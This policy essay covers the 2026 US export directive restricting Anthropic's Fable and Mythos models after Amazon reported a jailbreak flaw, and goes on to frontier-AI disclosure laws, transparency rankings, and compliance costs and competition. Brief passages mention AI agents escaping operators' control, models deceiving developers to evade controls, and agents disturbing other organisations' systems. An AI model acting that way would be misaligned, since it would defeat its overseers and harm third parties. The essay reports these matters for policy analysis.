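On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations and for its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the restrictions on Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to general use the next day.

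In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to officials, according to DW's account of a letter that Reuters saw. Lutnick could bring the restrictions back if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The promise to cooperate on future models may matter most, since the original directive covered only two existing ones.

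### What each side said

The administration gave little public explanation. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Axios reported a more specific complaint from the administration, that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. If so, Lutnick was reacting to the company's conduct as well as to the flaw.

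Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and argued that the flaw was trivial. It said that in its own tests, less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same weaknesses, and all eight other models could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company said applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

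If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable only denied attackers what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. This fits the company's account, but it is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's findings. None of this answers the complaint about Anthropic's response, because its published timeline omits when Amazon first raised the problem and what Anthropic did about it before 12 June.

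### The legal basis for the directive

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world, which Just Security called unprecedented. A year earlier, the department had announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's export rule for AI because it would burden companies and stifle innovation.

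Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what authority he had used. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they presume that he used 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a rule about technology that foreign military intelligence might use. Bloomberg's description of the laws Lutnick cited is consistent with that.

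The rule doesn't clearly cover what he did. Officials might plausibly claim that access to Fable by some users in China posed an unacceptable risk of "military intelligence end use", but that claim is much harder to make about a nurse in Canada or an engineer on Anthropic's own staff. The House members asked for the factual basis for the controls and whether officials had tested other developers' models by the same standard. They also asked whether the department had followed the process that Congress requires before it controls an emerging technology, which includes consulting other agencies and giving public notice. Because Anthropic complied and the controls ended after 18 days, no court answered these questions.

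### Officials see more and the public sees less

Disclosure to government increased. On 30 June Anthropic promised to give officials more early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government research. In his letter, Lutnick tied the end of the controls to Anthropic's commitments, so the link to the directive is unusually direct. But the directive was not the only cause. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and three other companies had signed testing agreements a month before the recall.

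Some of this restored access to information that the government had given up. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had required companies to share safety test results with officials, including whether users could bypass a model's safeguards. Trump scrapped that requirement, as Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* recounts. Officials then had to negotiate with each company for similar information.

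The public gained very little from this. People outside the process cannot find out where the threshold lies, whether a model crossed it or how the model scored. It can even be unclear whether officials made a decision. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. When OpenAI later announced a wide release, the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, which, if true, means that nobody in government is answerable for it.

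The recall led Anthropic to publish more about Fable, including a detailed description of how its filters work and why they block some harmless requests. Almost everything the public knows about the episode comes from the company or from leaked letters. Anthropic had customers to reassure and a grievance to air, motives that a company in a quiet negotiation lacks. OpenAI said during its own review that such reviews were not sustainable, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive" afterward. He may have meant it, although OpenAI would also need officials' goodwill for its next model.

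### Incentives to report or hide flaws

Security depends on people reporting flaws before attackers find them. The recall gave developers a reason not to report them, because Anthropic lost its newest product for more than two weeks over a flaw it considered minor. A company that finds a similar weakness in its own model might now fix it without telling anyone. An outside researcher who likes using a model might also hesitate to report a flaw, while a competitor could see reporting one to the government as an opportunity. Amazon sells AI that competes with Claude, although it also stood to lose from the recall as a shareholder and reseller.

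This worry is reasonable, but it is based on incentives, not on any known case of a withheld report. Developers also have an incentive to disclose flaws, because hiding one is risky when outsiders can find it independently, as Amazon did. If officials did act because Anthropic dismissed a warning, other developers have good reason to take warnings seriously. Anthropic responded by opening a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks and promising to notify officials of significant ones.

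A shared standard of severity would reduce the incentive to hide minor flaws, because developers would know which findings might lead to a recall. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its current proposal would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
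- how easily someone could discover it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are correct. A source told Axios that a framework like this might have prevented the export controls. However, developers have an interest in a standard that rates most flaws as minor, so officials would need to check the scores themselves.

### Access for approved customers

At first, Anthropic restricted Mythos voluntarily and picked the users itself. By late June, the Commerce Department was approving users by name, and the new executive order provides for developers and officials to choose early users together.

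The limits on access were temporary for ordinary users, since both Fable and GPT-5.6 became widely available in July. They lasted longer for the models best at finding weaknesses in software. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working out with the government which other American and foreign partners could use Mythos 5. Organisations in allied countries therefore depend on the US government for access to a tool that could help them defend their own systems, and there are no published criteria for granting it.

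### The case for secrecy and speed

Some secrecy is easy to defend. If officials published their benchmark, developers could train models to do well on it, and attackers might learn which techniques to try. Officials have also said the framework is still changing. But these reasons justify keeping the tests secret far more than they justify keeping the rules secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

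The need for speed is a good argument for the directive of 12 June. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If Lutnick believed the model could help users attack computer systems, he could not reasonably wait months for public comments on a proposed rule. An "is informed" letter took effect within hours, and the department removed the controls quickly once it was satisfied. Urgency can justify acting before giving reasons, but it does not explain why the department had still not published its reasons when it lifted the controls.

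The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can test models before release and still publish results. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart released joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports showed how each model performed in areas such as biology and cyber operations, and how it compared with earlier models. But developers take part voluntarily, and the institute decides what to publish and cannot block a release. Its budget is also about eight times CAISSI's, which may explain part of the difference between them. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since the American office published findings on a small budget until the summer of 2026.

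In October, CAISSI and two other agencies issued voluntary guidance on incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. The agencies asked developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Three weeks later, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI was still not publishing its own research.

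## What developers tell the public, by law and by choice

American officials now publish little about the models they test, so most of what the public knows about frontier AI comes from the developers. American developers published safety documents voluntarily until January 2026, when California began requiring some of these documents. New York and Illinois have since copied most of California's law, and the European Union has its own rules. All of these laws also require companies to give officials information that the public does not see.

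### California's SB 53

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have regulated frontier models more heavily than its successor, SB 53, which became law in September 2025. In an analysis, the California State Assembly calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only a few models exceed that threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

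A large developer has to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. They include how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, when it brings in outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Each company writes its own safety standard and then has to follow it, so a vague framework is easier to obey than a strict one. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

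The developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. Developers can include this in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with each model.

A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, even if the model is more capable than anything the company sells. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so government testing does not trigger publication. The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The state's public records law does not cover these summaries.

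Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, but they do not have to send it to anyone.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A federal agency could therefore release a company from one of the law's requirements by putting a secrecy clause in a contract. This gives the federal government some control over what a state can make public, without any new federal law.

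### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* recounts, and the amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue test for large developers, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes as narrowing the law's reach.

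The White House was trying to limit state AI laws at the time by threatening lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The amended text copies California's law so closely that a wish for matching rules explains the weaker penalties at least as well as White House pressure does.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes further than California's law in a few places. Developers have to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework. The state office that administers the law can also write rules requiring developers to publish more, including information about incidents after they happen.

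New York also requires developers to disclose their owners. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a listed company need only name holders of 50% or more. OpenAI would have to list Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic, which went public six weeks before the law takes effect, would not have to list Amazon or Google, although its share prospectus has already disclosed their stakes.

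Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires annual outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and reports whether the company has substantially complied. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

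The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can forbid note-taking. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version, so the auditor may know more than the regulator. Even so, an outsider will have compared the company's public claims with its internal records, which readers of a system card cannot do.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to more models than the three state safety laws. It also requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train each model. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the websites they took the most material from. They have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market in August 2025. Since January 2026, California has also required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets,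 under a separate law, AB 2013.

The act imposes further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it give the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

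California therefore gives the public a firmer right than Europe does to see a company's safety framework.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Developers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 operations |
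| Published | Safety framework, report on each release | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus redacted annual audit | Training-data summary; safety summaries where necessary |
| For officials | Incidents, risks from internal use | Same, plus ownership statement | Same as New York | Technical documentation, full framework and model reports, incidents |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
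| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. California's maximum fine equals about 15 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. The European maximum, 3% of revenue, would be hundreds of millions of dollars.

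### Why most incidents stay outside the state laws

All three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. An event qualifies if someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters and this leads to death or injury, if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, or if a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured. It also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

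These definitions exclude much of what went wrong in 2026. SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report that its AI agents had disturbed other organisations' systems unless someone was hurt, the damage was enormous or the agents had deceived Anthropic itself. The flaw that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would not have qualified either, because it involved a person tricking the model rather than the model deceiving its developer. The European code is broader and requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, whether or not anyone is injured.

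All three states also exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Instead, the public will get an annual summary with the companies' names removed, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials may have to remove most of the useful detail to keep a company anonymous.

Reports from employees have similar limits. California and Illinois protect workers responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger to officials or to certain colleagues, but the new provisions do not protect workers who go to journalists. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

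So the public still depends on companies, victims and reporters to learn about particular incidents. It learned of the Fable recall from Anthropic's explanation to customers and a leaked letter, neither of which resulted from a disclosure law. A company that can handle an incident without interrupting service has less reason to disclose it.

There are fair reasons to keep the initial report confidential, but they support a delay more than permanent secrecy. California's legislature wrote that publishing incident reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response. Companies may also report more candidly if officials will not share the report with competitors or people who might sue. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require a public account once the danger has passed.

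### What the Transparency Index measured

The best long-run evidence on voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. They score each company on 100 indicators covering the resources used to build its main model, the model itself, and how people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

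| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers collected public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered the rest | 41 | 95 |

Much of the improvement in 2024 came from asking companies for information. Companies that prepared reports for the index disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). This information was mostly about the workers who create training data, the computing used in training, and how companies enforce their usage policies.

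Companies were less willing to take part in the next edition. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%, although seven of the nine companies scored in both years still did so. Anthropic was among those that submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025. Its score fell by only 5 points, leaving it near the top of the large developers. Google lost 6 points, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Mistral, a French developer, lost the most, 37 points. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, improved their scores.

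The fall in the average from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline. The four companies new to the index in 2025 all scored poorly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and the image company Midjourney (14). Without them the average would have been about 49. The researchers also rewrote many indicators and made several harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less.

Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Rankings, which are less sensitive than scores to a change in the test, also shifted a great deal. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

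Companies were most secretive in 2025 about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. Disclosure about computing power had been one of the main areas of improvement a year earlier. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Developers were more willing to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a high score reflects a model's ability or its training on the test material.

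Government pressure in 2026 cannot explain this decline, because the researchers had finished scoring by October 2025. The index also cannot show what SB 53 achieved, because the law took effect three months later. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, was already describing companies as becoming less transparent. The trend towards secrecy therefore predates the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so competition is a more plausible cause than officials' threats.

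Commercial incentives also seem to influence what companies disclose. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models, perhaps because business customers ask. Five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, all had middling scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

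### Reasons for silence

Companies withhold different information for different reasons. A description of a model's architecture or training methods could save a competitor months of work, while a list of training sources could help a publisher sue. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, so a company's lawyers would probably advise against publishing such a list voluntarily. This may be why training data has been among the most opaque subjects in every edition of the index. If the public ought to have this information, companies' reluctance to volunteer it is a good reason for a law to require it.

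Security is a strong reason to withhold some information. Attackers, including foreign intelligence services, could use the details of an unfixed flaw or of how a company guards its model's parameters. An evaluation that explains exactly how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. The company can usually still publish the conclusion, the name of the tester and the type of safeguard it added.

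Security explains much less of the secrecy than companies might like to claim. A spy would probably gain little from knowing how much water a data centre used or what a company pays the people who label its data. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have let anyone download their models and still scored in the bottom half of the index. Fear of model theft can't explain their secrecy, although their training methods may still be worth protecting. IBM, which scored 95, shows that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business, though it is not competing at the frontier and has fewer secrets that a rival would want.

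The state laws require companies to justify their redactions publicly, which could help separate good reasons from convenient ones. Nobody routinely checks those justifications against the redacted text, though. Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors will see that text, but their job is to assess compliance with the act's publication duties, and they may leave redactions to the company's judgment.

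### Bostrom on when openness is dangerous

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness could make advanced AI more dangerous even if every company published honestly and no attacker misused the information.

He argues that a developer that is a year ahead can spend some of that year making its system safer and still finish first. If it publishes its code and scientific results, its rivals can catch up. In a close race, any safety measure that causes a delay or limits performance may let a rival that skipped it win. Openness would then make a company that took too little care more likely to win.

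Bostrom separated openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals because they have different effects, and he did not conclude that developers should keep everything secret. Sharing a safety technique helps whoever finishes first to build a safer system. Openness about goals lets outsiders object before a developer achieves something they would oppose. Openness about capabilities is harder to judge, because it gives governments time to prepare but also lets competitors see how close the race is. He thought more openness would mostly be beneficial in the short term, since more people could use and build on existing work.

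A simple mathematical model supports his worry about capabilities. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that each choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed, where the team with the best combination of skill and speed wins. In the model, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to give up just enough safety to take the lead.

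The answer also depends on whose welfare counts. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept more risk to get the benefits of advanced AI sooner, since many of those people would never benefit if there were a long delay. People who give equal weight to future generations would want more caution, because a catastrophe could deprive all of those generations of a future.

Bostrom's argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety, which is uncertain. If leading developers think, as Anthropic appears to, that they can slow down only together, secrecy would protect their lead without making them much more cautious. It would also make it harder for outsiders to notice that they were not being careful.

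Bostrom's distinctions are still useful for judging disclosure rules. The three state laws require developers to publish mainly safety methods and summaries of risk assessments, and do not require them to publish code, model parameters or training techniques. Most of what they must publish is the kind of information Bostrom thought it good to share, although the results of a risk assessment reveal something about a model's capabilities. The Transparency Index, by contrast, also gives points for releasing code and parameters and for describing the architecture. A higher score is better for researchers and customers, but on Bostrom's argument it is not always better for safety.

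If a developer gives sensitive information only to officials, they can oversee it without helping its rivals, provided they have the skill and the will to act on what they learn. The public cannot easily tell whether officials have that skill and will when the reports and the government's response are both secret.

### Adding to voluntary disclosure or replacing it

The state laws require much of what the main developers were already doing. The California and New York legislatures both wrote in their acts that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. Much of the legal duty for a company like Anthropic is to keep publishing documents it already published. The laws probably matter more for a company that would otherwise publish little, such as xAI, and for any company tempted to stop publishing.

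Under these laws, a developer can also no longer quietly abandon its published framework, and it can face a penalty for misleading the public about catastrophic risk or for breaking its own rules. Officials receive information about internal use that companies previously had no general duty to give them. These requirements add to voluntary disclosure, but only modestly while the fines are so low.

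Companies may come to publish no more than the law requires. Lawyers who have to check every public statement about catastrophic risk may prefer fewer statements, and a company that has met its legal duties can cite that when researchers ask for more. Some companies refused to send reports to the index in 2025 even without that justification, since SB 53 was not yet in force.

The European evidence leans slightly the other way. Companies that signed the EU code scored a little higher on the index than those that did not, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models. But more open companies may have been more willing to sign in the first place, and Meta, whose score had halved, refused to sign.

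On balance, disclosure laws lead companies to say more about safety and leave most other subjects to their choice. The main exception is training data, which both the EU and California require developers to summarize publicly. If the laws were replacing voluntary disclosure, large developers would publish less from 2026 about subjects the laws don't cover, such as energy use and model design, while similar companies below the legal thresholds would not publish less about them.

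## Compliance costs, merger review and the number of developers

Obeying a disclosure law costs money, and critics of AI regulation argue that only the largest developers can easily afford it. If they are right, rules meant to make developers more accountable would also reduce their number. Merger law is supposed to have the opposite effect by stopping large companies from buying up their competitors. Both kinds of law could change the number of developers, but so far their effects look small compared with the effect of computing costs.

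### How fixed costs limit the number of firms

A fixed cost, such as training a model or writing a safety framework, stays the same however much a company sells. The higher the fixed cost, the more each company must earn to recover it, and the fewer companies a market can support.

Economists have a standard model of this. Suppose the price is P = a − bQ, where Q is the industry's total sales, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how fast the price falls as sales rise. Each of n identical firms pays c for every unit it sells, plus a fixed cost F, and decides how much to sell given what the others are selling. In equilibrium each firm sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units at a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1), so its profit before fixed costs is

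(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

New firms enter until this profit only just covers F. Setting the two equal gives

n + 1 = (a − c) / √(bF)

If (a − c)/√b is 12, the market supports 11 firms at a fixed cost of 1 and 5 firms at a fixed cost of 4. Quadrupling the cost reduces the number of firms by slightly more than half, rather than by three quarters, because every firm that leaves makes the market more profitable for the rest.

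Suppose, for illustration, that building a frontier model costs $5 billion and a new law adds $50 million, enough to pay a hundred people $500,000 each. F rises by 1%, so n + 1 falls by about 0.5%, which in an industry of five firms means from 6 to 5.97. Because the number of firms must be whole, it usually wouldn't change. In the worked example, the market supports exactly five firms at any fixed cost between about 2.9 and 4, so a 1% increase would drive a firm out only if it was barely breaking even.

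The same $50 million in compliance costs would matter far more to small companies. If their other fixed costs were also $50 million, F would double and n + 1 would fall by 29%. A market that had supported 11 of them would support only seven. Compliance costs alone can hardly reduce the number of frontier developers, but they could heavily burden smaller developers unless the law exempts them.

### What the model leaves out

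The model takes F as given, but frontier developers choose how much to spend on training, and they spend more to outdo one another. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton showed that growth in this kind of industry may increase each firm's spending rather than the number of firms. The model also treats developers as identical, but Google and Meta can draw on advertising income, and investors may fund a startup's losses for years.

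The illustrative $50 million compliance bill also excludes the cost of delay. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came to about $90 million a day. If an order like the June export directive cost a company of that size a tenth of its revenue for 18 days, the company would lose about $160 million, more than three times that bill. Anthropic could keep selling its older models while Fable was unavailable, but a startup with one product could lose all its revenue while the order lasted. Unpredictable orders may deter new companies more than disclosure laws do, because companies can budget for a published rule but not for an order like that.

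Having fewer firms does not always make society worse off, either. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) that too many firms tend to enter in models like this one, because a new entrant takes some of its sales from rivals while spending F again. But people who worry about concentration in AI are often concerned about political power as well as prices, and the model does not include political power.

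### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman took his side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

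The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the post. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks objected to any dedicated AI regulator, comparing it to the state offices that issue driving licences. Sacks predicted long queues of models for approval, and thought the United States would fall behind China because China would not accept the same constraints. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. He also points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although a restaurant costs much less to open than an AI laboratory.

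Max von Thun, of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, shares some of Sacks's suspicion but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He told Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' views on safety are genuine. But the companies are also spending enormous sums while cheaper competitors catch up, which gives them a commercial reason to want rules that hold those competitors back. He wants governments to regulate AI without letting the developers "form a safety cartel", and he points to the EU's AI Act as an example. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

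Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. According to Kahn, Amodei noted that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models.

### Thresholds and official estimates

Amodei is largely right about the American laws. The main duties in California, New York and Illinois start at $500 million in annual revenue, so a startup below that figure could train a model as large as its biggest competitors' without taking on those duties. For a company at the threshold, $50 million in compliance costs would be 10% of revenue, and publishing a framework and some reports should cost much less.

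The European rules can cover smaller companies because the AI Act has no revenue test. A company like Mistral could face even the heavier duties with a small fraction of OpenAI's revenue.

Official estimates of compliance costs mostly concern other kinds of AI. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act considered products such as software for screening job applicants, and it was written before the act had any rules for general-purpose models. It put compliance at roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" system costing €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's cost, a much larger share than in the frontier example.

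The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit the disclosure laws well, since Anthropic has to obey them and most of its would-be competitors don't. It fits compulsory approval before release better, because waiting for approval would delay every company, but established ones could earn money from their existing products in the meantime. Companies can also capture a regulator by persuading officials to adopt the companies' idea of what counts as safe. This need not burden anyone else, and an exemption for small firms wouldn't prevent it.

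### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful comparison because economists have studied its effects on competition closely. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics. Shortly after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers, and concentration among the suppliers had risen 17% because websites were more likely to drop small ones. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers.

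Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found a similar pattern across more than 110,000 websites. All the suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million phone apps in Google's store and concluded that the law caused about a third of them to disappear and halved the number of new ones.

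These studies support the critics' case against rules that apply to companies of every size. The GDPR covers one-person app developers as well as Google, but the state AI laws mostly exempt small companies, so there is no reason to expect the same losses from them.

The website studies also suggest that cautious customers could shrink a small developer's market even if the law exempts that developer. The websites chose which suppliers to drop, and many probably thought a big company was the safer choice. Defence contractors who avoided Claude in work that the Pentagon's designation didn't cover made a similar judgment.

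### Open-weight developers

Some rules are harder for open-weight developers to follow, however much money they have. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off within hours, train a better filter and put it back on sale. A company that has released a model's parameters can't do this. Others can also remove the model's refusals and distribute the altered version, and Tom's Hardware notes that many such versions are already available for download.

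An open-weight developer therefore has only one chance to get its safeguards right. If officials were likely to demand changes after release, a cautious company would test for longer, release a weaker model or withhold the parameters. An open-weight developer would also struggle to meet any duty to monitor how people use its model, because the model runs on other people's computers.

The same facts also support stricter rules. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that proves dangerous after release, which is a good reason to test it more carefully beforehand. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. Sacks thinks frontier AI is too powerful to centralise. The state laws set neither stricter nor looser thresholds for open-weight developers than for closed ones, so an open-weight company with little revenue escapes most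 of the duties however risky its model is.

The established developers have a commercial interest here. A September 2026 Mozilla report, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington that summer about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, believes the companies are worried about safety but also feel "commercial anxiety".

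Losing an open-weight developer would also harm competition more than losing a closed one of the same size. Anyone can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so one developer can supply many competing sellers, though Amodei notes that those sellers need enough chips to run the model.

### Merger review and the deals that avoid it

The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a large acquisition of shares or assets, and then to wait, at first for up to 30 days. The agencies can sue to stop a deal that may substantially lessen competition. They challenged only three startup acquisitions between 2012 and 2019. Between 2020 and 2023 they challenged 14, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Impact of Antitrust Enforcement on Startup Exits*.

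Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025), in *No Exit*, found that startups that could no longer sell themselves did not go public instead. They and their would-be buyers looked for other arrangements. In one, the large company hires a startup's key staff and pays to license its technology, but leaves the startup itself in existence.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection set the pattern in March 2024. Inflection, an AI developer valued at $4 billion, had about 70 employees. Its founders left for Microsoft and took nearly all the staff with them. Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to ProMarket's *Antitrust's Hydraulic Effects on Startups* (2026). Inflection used the money to pay off its investors and, under new management, began selling technology to businesses. Neither company notified the American authorities.

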